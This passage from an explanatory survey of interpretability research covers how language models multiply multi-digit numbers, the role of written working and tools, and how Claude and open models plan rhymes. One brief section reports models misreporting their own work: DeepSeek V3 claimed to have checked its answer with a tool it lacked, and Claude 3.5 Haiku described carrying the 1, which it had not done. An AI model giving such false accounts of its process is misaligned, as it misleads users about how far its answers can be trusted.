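Bai and colleagues found that the successful network's first layer stores pairs of digits and its second layer retrieves them. For the hundreds digit of a product, the network needs *a*₂*b*₀, *a*₁*b*₁ and *a*₀*b*₂, plus the carry from earlier columns. When it reads *b*₀, first-layer heads attend to *a*₂ and *b*₀ and store the pair at that position. At *b*₂, one head stores *a*₁ with *b*₁ and another stores *a*₀ with *b*₂. The two pairs for the tens column are stored at the position of the first answer digit. To produce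 the hundreds digit, second-layer heads attend to these positions and retrieve the stored pairs. The researchers are less sure how the network gets *a*₀*b*₀, which matters little for this digit.

A head stores a weighted sum of two lists of numbers, one for each digit, rather than the digits' product. The sum is enough to identify the two digits, and therefore to determine their product. In the final layer, the ten digits lie at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. This arrangement combines circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, similar to those in GPT-J. The network that failed had no such arrangement.

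Two tests confirmed that the networks used different information. When the researchers changed one digit of the question, the middle digits of the answer responded as they should in the successful network but not in the other. A probe could also read the column total, such as the 49 for the thousands digit of 8331 × 5015, much more accurately from the successful network.

This suggested the third method. Bai and colleagues kept the ordinary training but also made two second-layer heads predict the column total at each digit, which contains everything the network needs for that digit and the next carry. Accuracy rose to 99% with no written working at any stage, so even a two-layer transformer can learn to multiply four-digit numbers. The "can't" in the paper's title applies only to ordinary training, and even then not to every model. The paper cites earlier work in which a model with two billion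 weights reached 95% with ordinary fine-tuning.

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, disputes the claim that multiplication is hard because each digit depends on distant ones. In longhand, every step involves only neighbouring digits. Wei argues that the distances appear when we write the digits in a single line and ask a transformer for the answer in a fixed number of steps. As evidence, Wei arranged the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid and trained a network with only 321 weights to update each cell repeatedly from its neighbours. After training on numbers of two to six binary digits, the network made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits.

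This shows that the procedure is simple, but the comparison favors the small network because the grid already contains all the digit products. The grid also does little to help a language model, which has to read digits in a line. A transformer that Wei trained on the same grid learned the single step perfectly but failed when it had to repeat it. The disagreement with Bai and colleagues is therefore mostly about what causes the failure. Wei adds that changes in training alone have raised accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9%. He also says that each token a transformer writes in its working gives it one more step of computation.

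### Writing the working down

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) were among the first to have language models write out intermediate steps. They noticed that models did well on tasks they could finish in one pass but struggled to add long numbers. They trained models to write these steps in a "scratchpad" before answering, and the models became much better at long addition and at working out what a program would do.

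The product of 8331 and 5015 shows why this works. A model could write it out in these lines:

| Line | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| 8331 × 5 = 41,655 | multiply by one digit |
| 8331 × 10 = 83,310 | copy and add a zero |
| 41,655 + 83,310 = 124,965 | add two numbers |
| 8331 × 5000 = 41,655,000 | copy the first line and add three zeros |
| 124,965 + 41,655,000 = 41,779,965 | add two numbers |

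If the model doesn't write out the working, it has to combine ten products and the carries between them internally to get the thousands digit of the answer. When it does write out the working, each digit in the first line needs one new product and a carry. Once the model has written 41,655, every later pass can use that number as input, like "Texas" in the Dallas example. The fourth line needs no new multiplication because its digits are already on the page. Writing out the working splits one long calculation into short ones, which the model can do the way it does any short sum.

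The 2026 survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* describes the scratchpad as a persistent working memory, which fits this account. It also mentions that the text becomes harder to use reliably as it grows with the calculation, and that nothing in it checks that each line follows from the one before.

*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) gives an example of the second weakness. Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, had to multiply 62 by 79 in longhand. It correctly wrote 9 × 62 = 558 and 70 × 62 = 4340, but added them to get 4858 instead of 4898. After further training by reinforcement learning, it got the sum right.

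Each line of working also has to be a small enough step. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a six-layer model with about 10.6 million weights added two numbers almost perfectly. In multi-digit multiplication, it got the single-digit products right and put the zeros in the right places, but it scored 0.0%. Most of its errors arose in the last line, where the format required it to add as many as nine numbers without a running total. The working for 8331 × 5015 above avoids this by adding after each multiplication.

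Dziri and colleagues were more pessimistic about scratchpads in 2023. They trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, and in a separate experiment on multiplications with full working. In both cases the model was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it was trained on and failed on larger ones. They continued training far beyond the point where accuracy levelled off, at a cost of $50,000 without the working and $40,000 with it, but found no sudden improvement like that in modular addition. They concluded that the model was matching pieces of calculations from its training data, and that generating one token after another was a fundamental obstacle that written working couldn't remove.

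Their evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second. They also argued that errors accumulate, which remains a constraint. If each step is right 99.9% of the time, a 100-step calculation is right only about 90% of the time. But this sets no fixed limit on length, because a model can go further if it makes fewer errors per step or if it checks and corrects its lines. Later results support this.

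### Current models with and without working

Several companies now offer models that write long reasoning before they answer, and users can often turn this up or down. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compares the settings. An answer counted as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right. In the table below, "little" means the minimal setting for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and no reasoning for the others:

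| Model | Addition, little | Addition, maximal | Multiplication, little | Multiplication, maximal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 98.4% | 14.2% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 91.0% | 20.6% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.2% | 84.0% | 13.6% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 74.6% | 92.4% | 20.2% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.4% | 92.0% | 18.2% | 64.2% |

Reasoning helped every model, though not equally. It helped more with multiplication than with addition, as expected given how many products contribute to each middle digit. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar multiplication scores without reasoning, but with it GPT-5 was more than twice as accurate as Gemini.

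At least one large language model can now usually multiply four-digit numbers without writing out the steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave models 1,000 four-digit multiplications with reasoning switched off and made them answer at once. After ten solved examples, Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% right. Small transformers failed to learn this task through ordinary training, but we can't tell from the score what in Qwen's training made the difference.

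*LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test by the developer sanand0, gave each model seven multiplications, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, five times each. In May 2025, no model solved the last one. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right. The page doesn't state whether the models reasoned before answering, so the result is a better guide to what users can expect than to what a model can do without intermediate steps. Some of the numbers also follow such a regular pattern that their product may well appear in training text.

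In one of the earlier results, OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote 8,901,234 as 9,000,000 − 98,766 to make the multiplication easier, as a person might.

More reasoning sometimes lowers accuracy. Ni tested Gemini 3 on a wide range of short number tasks, including arithmetic, comparison and conversion. Switching from minimal to high reasoning raised accuracy from 63.4% to 85.0% on longer inputs but lowered it from 92.5% to 86.4% on shorter ones. High reasoning also used 21 times as many tokens, about 6,250 per question instead of 290. Ni attributes the gain to extra working memory for carries, column alignment and intermediate results, and suggests that when a model already knows what to do, extra steps give it more chances to make mistakes.

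### Calculators and code

A model with access to a tool can avoid doing the calculation itself. For 8331 × 5015, it writes a short request, such as a line of Python code containing "8331*5015". Software outside the model detects the request, runs the code on an ordinary processor and inserts the result, 41779965, into the text. The model still has to call the tool when needed, put the right numbers into the request and copy the result correctly into its reply.

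In tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution usually wrote a short Python script and was by far the most reliable at long sums. It still made some errors because it either didn't use the tool or miscopied the result. In a word problem, a model can also get the answer wrong by passing the wrong numbers to the tool, even though the tool calculates correctly.

Users can't always see which of these happened. The best sign is a record made by the software, such as a code block with its output or a notice that the assistant ran a program. Developers who connect to a model directly can usually see each tool call and can choose not to offer any tools. The model may have produced every line of a long written calculation by predicting tokens, so the calculation isn't evidence of a tool. A correct answer doesn't show whether the model used one either, because the best models can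 now multiply long numbers without help. Bai and colleagues note that some commercial models that solve such problems may rely on tools.

A model's own account of how it calculated is also unreliable evidence. In sanand0's test, DeepSeek V3's response cited a check with a "reliable computational tool" that the model didn't have. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation similarly described carrying the 1, which the model hadn't done.

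A user without a calculator can catch many errors with an old method called casting out nines. The user adds up the digits of each number, repeating until one digit is left. For 62 × 79, this gives 8 and 7. Their product, 56, reduces the same way to 11 and then 2, so the right answer must also reduce to 2. Qwen3-8B's answer of 4858 reduces to 7, so it is wrong, while 4898 passes. The test always catches a single carry that is off by one, because that error changes the answer by a power of ten. It misses swapped digits and missing zeros. Checking only the last digit is much less useful, since a model is most likely to get that digit right.

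## A rhyming couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku

When a model writes a long sum from left to right, the first digit depends on digits that come later. A rhyming couplet poses a similar problem, because the words of the second line have to lead to a rhyme at the end.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They took the most probable token at each step, and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The second line rhymes with the first on two syllables and explains why he grabbed the carrot.

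### Improvising or planning

One possibility is that the model improvises. It would write "His hunger was like a starving" without representing how the line will end, and the rhyme would affect only its choice of the last word. Some features would then raise the scores of words that make sense, such as "wolf", "lion" and "rabbit", and others would raise the scores of words that rhyme with "grab it". The model would choose "rabbit" because both sets of features raise its score, much as it chooses 95 in 36+59.

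The other possibility is that the model selects "rabbit" before it starts the line and then writes the line to end with it. This is safer, since a model that waits until the end to choose a rhyme can easily get stuck. If the line had begun "His hunger was as big as an", hardly any word would both fit and rhyme.

The finished couplet can't show whether the model planned the rhyme or improvised it, because both can produce the same words. Anthropic reports that its researchers set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead, which makes it less likely that they found planning because they were looking for it.

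### "Rabbit" at the line break

The researchers built an attribution graph backwards from the final word, "rabbit". Important parts of the graph were at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

The path begins at "it", the last word of the first line. Features there activate features for rhymes with "eet", "it" or "et", which in turn activate features for words that could end the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit". At the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features from the line break feed into features for saying "rabbit", which raise that token's score. The full graph also contains features for words with an "ab" sound, as in "grab", so the model represents more of the rhyme than its last syllable.

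This is forward planning because the model represents a later word before writing it, and that representation helps cause the model to write the word. "Rabbit" and "habit" are both active at the line break, so the model has a shortlist but no final choice yet. The line break is a convenient place to hold these candidates because the first line is complete, the second has not been started, and attention heads at every later position can copy from there.

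### Replacing the planned word

The researchers then tested the plan by changing features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit", the other candidate. When they injected a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme.

The researchers had found the "green" feature in another poem. It is also active when the model reads "green" in ordinary text, even when it is misspelled, so the model seems to use the same representation for a word it has read and a word it may write later.

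Lindsey and colleagues repeated the intervention at one token after another, each time suppressing "rabbit" and "habit", adding "green" and measuring the probability of the final word. The intervention had an effect only at the line break. If the features simply made their words more likely wherever they were active, with no plan involved, steering just before the last word should have worked at least as well. The result fits a model that stores the planned word at one position and retrieves it from there later.

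### Writing towards the planned word

To see whether the planned ending affects the rest of the line, the researchers computed a second graph, for the word "like" in the middle of the line. The same "rabbit" features appear in it. They promote a group of features for comparisons, which are typically active before phrases such as "like a". A comparison is a natural way to connect the man's hunger to a rabbit.

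Suppressing the "rabbit" features also changed this middle part of the line to wording that suits "habit". The original wording would no longer fit, because it would be odd to call hunger "like a starving habit". This is backward planning, in which the model chooses the words in between so that they lead to the planned one. The changed wording is stronger evidence of planning than the final word alone, because it shows that the plan affects a word that doesn't rhyme with anything.

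The researchers also had Haiku regenerate the whole second line after each intervention, using 500 samples per experiment to estimate how often each final word appeared. The sentence structure changed to suit the new ending.

They then injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem begins "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and the model's original second line ended in "night". With "green" injected, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Some results are more strained, such as a poem in which a bot named Claude "tried to be helpful and green".

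When Lindsey and colleagues injected the "rabbit" feature, one of the lines they list as a success ended in "a timid hare". This suggests that the feature partly represents the animal, not only the word. A plan that specifies only the meaning could still lead to a word that doesn't rhyme.

### Plans in about half the poems

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may have no feature for some planned words, so the method misses those plans, or that the model may not always plan.

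The 70% figure shows that Haiku usually follows a plan that researchers insert at the line break. It might do so even in poems where it would otherwise have improvised, so the figure can't show which explanation is right. Both could be partly right, since the transcoder leaves much of Haiku's activity unexplained and some rhymes are so easy to find that planning would help little. Tests of other models have also had mixed results.

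### How a model learns what words sound like

The graph contains features for sounds, even though Haiku receives text as tokens, not as sounds or letters. Spelling would be an unreliable guide to rhyme anyway, because the same sound can be spelled in different ways, as in "clean", "keen" and "machine".

Text contains indirect evidence of sound. Poems and song lyrics often put rhyming words at the ends of lines, dictionaries describe pronunciation, and writers put "an" before "hour" but "a" before "university". Training therefore favors representing sound if doing so helps the model predict such text.

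In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) looked for this knowledge in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained a probe to predict which of 44 English speech sounds a word contains from its token embedding alone. The probe was right for about 96% of single-token words but only 42% with random embeddings, so most of its success came from information in the model.

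They then changed the sounds. Each row of the probe gives a direction for one speech sound, so they could subtract the direction for a word's own vowel and add that for another:

new embedding = embedding + *c*(new vowel − old vowel)

Here *c* sets the strength. When asked for words that rhyme with "leet", which has the vowel in "see", the model tended to switch to words with the vowel in "bed" as *c* increased towards that vowel. At intermediate strengths, a third vowel sometimes appeared, which suggests that the directions for different vowels are related.

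To see how the model uses these sounds, McLaughlin and colleagues patched activity between two prompts. One asked for a rhyme for "clean" and the other for a rhyme for "track". The model's top answers were "keen" and "back". One attention head in layer 12 mattered far more than any other component. On a scale where 1 is the full difference between the two answers, it scored 0.48, compared with 0.19 for the next-highest component and 0.002 on average. The head attends to the word to be rhymed and copies information about its sound to the position where the model writes its answer. When the researchers converted the head's output for "clean" into tokens, the top tokens included a Hindi one pronounced "een", so the information isn't specific to English spelling.

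The researchers also checked 100 runs by hand. In 55, the head's output contained mostly similar-sounding tokens and the model found a rhyme. In another 25, the output was just as good but the model failed to rhyme. The model never found a rhyme without such output in these runs. The head therefore seems necessary but not sufficient, though the sample is small and the researchers judged it themselves.

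Switching off this head and two similar ones made the model write its rhyme for "plush" as a first letter, such as "l", followed by "ush", instead of as a single token. The result may or may not be a real rhyme. The model behaved normally when any one of the three heads was left on.

Linguists chart vowels by the position of the tongue, from front to back and from closed to open. McLaughlin and colleagues found much of the same order in Llama's activity, although a few vowels are out of place.

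These experiments show that training on text is enough to produce usable representations of sound, which is all that the rhyme features in Haiku require. But the model tested had about one billion weights and was listing rhymes, so Haiku may use a different mechanism when it writes verse.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, separated sound from spelling more strictly. They trained a classifier on the embeddings of about 9,000 words whose first letter and first sound are both vowels or both consonants, such as "apple" and "banana", and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". It classified all 41 exceptions correctly for a Llama model, 39 of 41 for a Qwen model and 49 of 50 for a Gemma model. A classifier that had only learned to recognise vowel letters would have got them all wrong.

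A single direction in the embeddings encodes whether a word takes "a" or "an". Kim and Lee created 500 artificial words by sampling embeddings similar to those of real words. When they varied only this direction, the models switched between "a" and "an" before these words.

But changing the direction had only a weak and inconsistent effect on the models' answers when the researchers asked them directly whether such a word begins with a vowel sound. Similarly, Haiku's explanation of how it adds differs from how it actually adds.

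### How training on the next token can reward looking ahead

Training a model to predict only the next token can make it prepare for a word that comes seven words later, because of how the training adjusts the weights.

For each passage, training adds up the errors at all positions. Write ℓⱼ for the error on the token that follows position *j*, and imagine that each position *i* has its own copy of the weights, θᵢ. The total adjustment then depends on the sum

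Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

The terms with *j* = *i* train the computation at a position to predict the next token better. The terms with *j* greater than *i* train it to help predict later tokens, and they exist because attention heads at later positions copy from earlier ones. If the model gives "rabbit" too low a probability at the end of a line, part of the correction passes back through those heads and changes what the model computes at the line break.

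Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, say a model is pre-caching when it computes something for later use that doesn't help with the present token. They use the term "breadcrumbs" for cases where the features that help most with the next token also happen to be useful later. Both leave information about future words in the model's activity, so a probe can't distinguish them.

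Wu and colleagues therefore trained some models "myopically", without the terms for later tokens. A myopic model can still leave breadcrumbs, but its training doesn't reward pre-caching. The performance gap between a myopic model and an ordinary one shows how much pre-caching matters for the task.

They first tried this on an artificial task where preparation helps. The network reads a series of random numbers and usually has to repeat the current one, but occasionally it has to give the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers instead. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a small network, so it does better to compute each sine when the number arrives. In the most extreme version, the sum was needed only 1% of the time, so about 90% of the sines (0.99¹⁰) were never used. The ordinary network computed them anyway. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and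 1.26 for one that always answers zero.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third route, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation learned at positions where it helps predict the next token also runs at positions where it doesn't.

They measured the three routes in a network trained on move lists from the board game Othello. Such networks learn to represent the board, including squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. For those squares, the contribution of the immediate next move was indistinguishable from zero (95% interval −4.69 to 2.74). Pre-caching made a small positive contribution (0.55 to 3.05), and circuit sharing probably made the largest (2.93 to 9.91). The network represented these squares less well than the ones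 that mattered for the next move.

### Why the pressure may be weak

Preparation helps less with ordinary text than with the artificial task. Wu and colleagues trained small GPT-2-type language models on ordinary text and found little pre-caching. They conclude that such models mostly leave breadcrumbs. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models and was no longer negligible in Pythia 2.8B, which has 2.8 billion weights.

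Networks trained to predict the next token can also fail to learn to prepare for later tokens when doing so would help. Rofin and colleagues cite Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) as evidence that, on certain synthetic tasks, networks keep only the information relevant to the next token.

One reason training puts only weak pressure on the model to plan is that it trains on poems people have already finished. By the time it has to predict "rabbit", the line already contains "hunger", "like" and "starving". The poet planned the line, so the model can use those words to predict the ending without planning it. The model doesn't have this help when it writes its own line.

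The same poems can reward planning more directly, though. A model that has predicted how the line will end will be better at predicting "like", several words before the rhyme. In Haiku, the "rabbit" features influence "like", so the plan helps with the next token at that position.

The choice between "a" and "an", as in the earlier "an accountant" example, is an everyday case of this kind, because to predict the article well, a model has to guess the word after it. Kim and Lee found that guess in the late layers, just before the article. The right word was among the top five predictions about 90% of the time, though they kept only examples where the model predicted both words correctly. When they changed the sound of the predicted word inside the models, at the layer where this worked best, the models switched articles in 84% to 90% of cases.

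How far ahead a model plans may also depend on its training data. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on text from an artificial grammar carried information mainly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths carried a comparatively large amount about later tokens. Rhyming verse resembles path-finding in that a fixed goal at the end constrains the steps before it. Most prose has no such goal.

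None of this shows which route produced the "rabbit" features. A myopic comparison requires training a second model from scratch, and Wu and colleagues' results for small models may not apply to a commercial one. Still, the trend with model size makes pre-caching in Haiku plausible.

### A planned rhyme in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic tested planned words again in a later model, with a method that doesn't need a transcoder. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens. For every token in the vocabulary, the lens finds a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to write that token, immediately or later. The researchers get this direction by averaging the effect over a thousand varied passages. They can then read a list of words from the model's activity at any position, or swap one word for another.

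The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When they replaced "fight" with "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light". The planned word affected a word before the rhyme, as it did with "like" in the carrot couplet.

The same behaviour appeared in a different model when studied with a different method, so the planning in Haiku is less likely to have been a product of the transcoder. But this is a single couplet, so it doesn't show how often Sonnet plans. It also doesn't show that Sonnet keeps its plan at the line break, because the researchers made the swap at every position, whereas in Haiku they had steered one token at a time. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers,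 says that the whole line changes after such a swap, but in the published example only the last two words do.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position over a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to write, so that they wouldn't block its output. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its sonnets became much worse than those of the smaller, unmodified Claude Haiku 4.5. Translation and summarising suffered too, so the damage wasn't specific to rhyme. Writing a sonnet seems to depend heavily on words that the model represents without writing them at that moment, such as a planned rhyme.

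## Whether open models plan their rhymes

Three studies from 2026 looked for planned rhymes in open models and reached different conclusions. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, call implicit planning a universal mechanism, present in models with as few as one billion weights. Hanna and Ameisen found that larger Qwen-3 models often identify a rhyme early but seldom write the line to lead up to it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models and found only one that stores the rhyme at the line break, as Haiku does.

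All three teams changed a model's activity at the end of the first line and checked whether the second line then rhymed differently. Beyond that, their methods differ:

| | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen | Ma and Rui |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 23 Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, 1 to 32 billion weights | Five Qwen-3 models, 0.6 to 14 billion | 14 Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, 0.6 to 70 billion |
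| Place of the change | Last word or line break | End of the first line | Last word and line break, separately |
| What they changed | Added the average difference between two rhymes | Switched transcoder features for sounds | Inserted activity from another prompt |
| Test of the words before the rhyme | Remove the first line and generate the last word again | Keep the first line and generate the last word again while steering | None |

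### What counts as a plan

Part of the disagreement is about what "planning" means. Maar and colleagues use "forward planning" to mean that activity at an earlier position encodes some property of a later word. The property can be a sound, so a representation of "-ight" counts as planning.

Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard for planning. A model's representation of a specific word or concept must cause the model to write it at least two tokens later, and must also cause the model to write words that prepare for it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas". If this makes it write "Austin" later, the first condition holds. But the model would write "is" without knowing the capital, so the second condition fails and this isn't planning in their sense.

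Ma and Rui ask where the model stores the rhyme. They call a position an active planning site only if replacing the activity there changes the rhyme. If a probe can read the coming rhyme at a position but replacing the activity there doesn't change the rhyme, they say only that the position is compatible with planning.

### "An" before "accountant"

The shortest plans span two tokens. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models 458 descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", each preceded by one completed example, and recorded which article the model wrote next. About a quarter of the descriptions called for "an".

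All the models did well where "a" was right, but the two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, wrote "a" every time. Accuracy on "an" rose with size, and only models with at least 14 billion weights succeeded consistently.

Most of the models that failed could still supply the noun when the researchers gave them the article. A similar test with numbers shows more clearly that a model can work out a later word without using it to choose an earlier one. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the right continuation is "is 1". The small models gave the right number even after the wrong verb, but when they chose the verb themselves, they wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". Models with at least eight billion weights always wrote "is" where it was needed.

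The "accountant" features could have affected the article without any planning, by directly raising the score of "an". To check, Hanna and Ameisen boosted these features again while holding all the model's other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, and boosting now lowered the right article's probability as often as it raised it. The planned word therefore seems to act largely through intermediate features for saying "a" or "an".

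Maar and colleagues ran a related test on all 23 of their models. They asked questions that suggest one of two nouns, such as "eye" or "heart", and near the end of each question they steered the model towards the other noun. In every model, the use of "a" and "an" shifted to suit the new noun.

The two tests measured different things, which is why this result seems to conflict with the small Qwen models that never wrote "an". Maar and colleagues put two solved examples in every prompt, one with "a bicycle" and one with "an airplane", which probably made "an" more likely from the start. They also counted any shift in how often the model used each article as an effect. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the model chooses the right article without help, which is harder.

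Maar and colleagues also tested whether steering changed a planned answer or only the word before it. When a question says that 4 of 7 keys were lost, Gemma3 27B normally continues "Now there" with "are 3". After steering at the question mark, it wrote "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the researchers instead added "is" to the prompt, it never wrote "1", so the steering must have changed the planned number as well as the verb. Steering worked unusually well on this prompt, though. Across the test questions whose answer was 3, it produced "1" only 9% of the time.

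Models seem to acquire such abilities one at a time. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, no Qwen-3 model wrote "la" in more than 60% of the cases that required it, and Hanna and Ameisen found few features for the planned noun. In Chinese, a measure word has to match the noun that follows. Replacing the features for the planned noun changed the measure word as expected in up to 52% of cases, though this test used only ten sentences.

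### Changing the rhyme at the last word

In a couplet, the second rhyming word comes about eight tokens after the line break on average. Maar and colleagues collected 105 first lines for each of ten rhymes and kept 20 per rhyme for testing. From the other 85, they calculated the average difference in the model's activity at the end of the line between one rhyme and another. To change the rhyme from "-ick" to "-ain", for example, they added 1.5 times this difference at one token and one layer.

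For example, given the first line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma2 9B continued with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". With the steering, it tended to end the line with "sun and rain" instead.

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models. Most wrote the new rhyme about as often as they normally wrote the correct one, and only the models that were worst at rhyming had much lower rates. The researchers used the layer and position where steering had the largest effect, so these rates may be slightly too high.

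Hanna and Ameisen had more modest success steering rhymes with transcoder features. Qwen-3 often represents a rhyme in parts, with one feature for the vowel and another for the final consonant. They pushed the features for the original rhyme below zero and multiplied those for a different rhyme by seven. The largest models then wrote the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without steering, Qwen-3 14B rhymed correctly in about 60% of couplets.

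Ma and Rui used activation patching on five pairs of first lines. The lines in each pair differ only in the last word, and the two words have similar meanings, such as "bliss" and "joy" or "fright" and "fear", so the sound changes while the topic stays nearly the same. The researchers supplied the first three words of the second line. When they replaced the activity from "bliss" with activity from "joy", one model completed "until they all" with "became a toy".

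The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme when they replaced the activity at every layer:

| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
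| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Each figure comes from 100 lines, so differences of a few points mean little. The 67% for Gemma-3 27B clearly differs from every other figure in its column.

### A plan or a different word to rhyme with

The last-word results may not show planning, because any model that rhymes has to use the last word of the first line at some point. Suppose a model improvises, using the activity at "brick" only when it produces the rhyming word. If researchers have changed that activity to represent "-ain", the model writes "rain", just as it would if they had replaced "brick" in the prompt with a word ending in "-ain".

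The activity at "brick" meets Maar and colleagues' definition of forward planning, because it encodes a property of the later word and helps cause that word. But under this definition, nearly any model that can rhyme plans forward, so calling forward planning "universal" is a weaker claim than it seems.

The researchers also checked whether the steering merely swaps one token for another. Many rhyming words end in the same letters, so a tokenizer might give them the same final token, but 51% to 72% of the rhyming words are single tokens, depending on the model family. The results changed little when the researchers used only first lines whose last word is a single token in every model. This is evidence that the steering changes a representation of the rhyme, but a model that improvises its rhymes would use the same representation.

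Steering also changes words that don't rhyme, which is better evidence of planning. In one couplet, steering Gemma3 27B towards "-ight" changed its most probable next token as early as the second word of the line. We would not expect this if the rhyme affected only the end of the line. However, replacing "brick" with "rain" in a prompt would also change the middle of the next line, because the poem would now be about rain. An average over 85 lines may still encode some meaning as well as sound. Maar and colleagues reduced this risk by replacing sets of lines in which too many ended in the same word.

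Changing the model's activity at the line break avoids part of this problem. A line break has no sound of its own, so changing the activity there can affect the rhyme only if the model copies the rhyme sound to that position before writing the second line.

### Rhymes that models store but don't use

Ma and Rui trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word from the activity at each position, and tested them on another 200. In the largest model of each family, the probes did much better at the line break than at the first few tokens of the second line. This gap grew with model size, from 11 percentage points in the smallest Gemma-3 model to 38 in the largest. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to eight billion weights, it was too small to distinguish from zero. The probes did far worse at predicting a token eight places ahead in ordinary prose.

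But replacing the activity at the line break had almost no effect on the rhyme in Qwen3 32B or Llama-3.1 70B. A likely reason is that attention heads at the line break routinely copy information from the last word, but no later head uses that information for the rhyme.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, obtained a similar result with Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion weights. He used pairs of four-line poems whose first three lines differ only in the last word of the third, which sets the rhyme for the fourth. He then replaced one poem's whole residual stream at the line break after the third line with the other poem's. The fourth line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the change, a difference that could easily be chance. The activity at that line break did differ between the two poems, so the model had recorded something about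 the last word there.

Jacopin also steered at the line break with transcoder features for saying a particular word. In 703 of 720 lines from Gemma 2 2B, the line began with the injected word, as in "Around the beach he soon found out". The rhyme at the end hardly changed. The intervention therefore strongly affected the next token but didn't work as a plan for the end of the line.

Jacopin treats these findings as limiting Anthropic's result for Haiku rather than refuting it. They also don't contradict the other studies. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui found one only in Gemma 3 27B, but they didn't test any Gemma 2 models.

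### The handoff in Gemma-3 27B

Ma and Rui then replaced the activity one layer at a time. In the early layers of Gemma-3 27B, which has 62 layers, replacing the activity at the last word was very effective at changing the rhyme. Around layer 30, this effect dropped sharply, and replacing the activity at the line break became effective instead. The new rhyme was most common when they replaced the activity at layer 33, appearing in 63% of lines (95% interval 48% to 78%).

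They call this a handoff. The rhyme's sound first appears at the last word, and attention heads then copy it to the line break. Changing the last word's activity in a layer before the copy also changes what reaches the line break, but changing it in a later layer no longer affects the rhyme. Qwen3 32B and Llama-3.1 70B have no such handoff. Replacing the last word's activity at any layer changed their rhymes, and replacing the line break's activity never did.

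To find the heads that copy the rhyme, Ma and Rui ranked heads by how strongly they attend from the line break to the last word. The top three give that word at least 95% of their attention. Replacing the output of any single head had no measurable effect, and replacing the outputs of the top three together had almost none. Replacing the outputs of the top five, three in layer 28 and two in layer 30, produced the new rhyme in 46% of lines.

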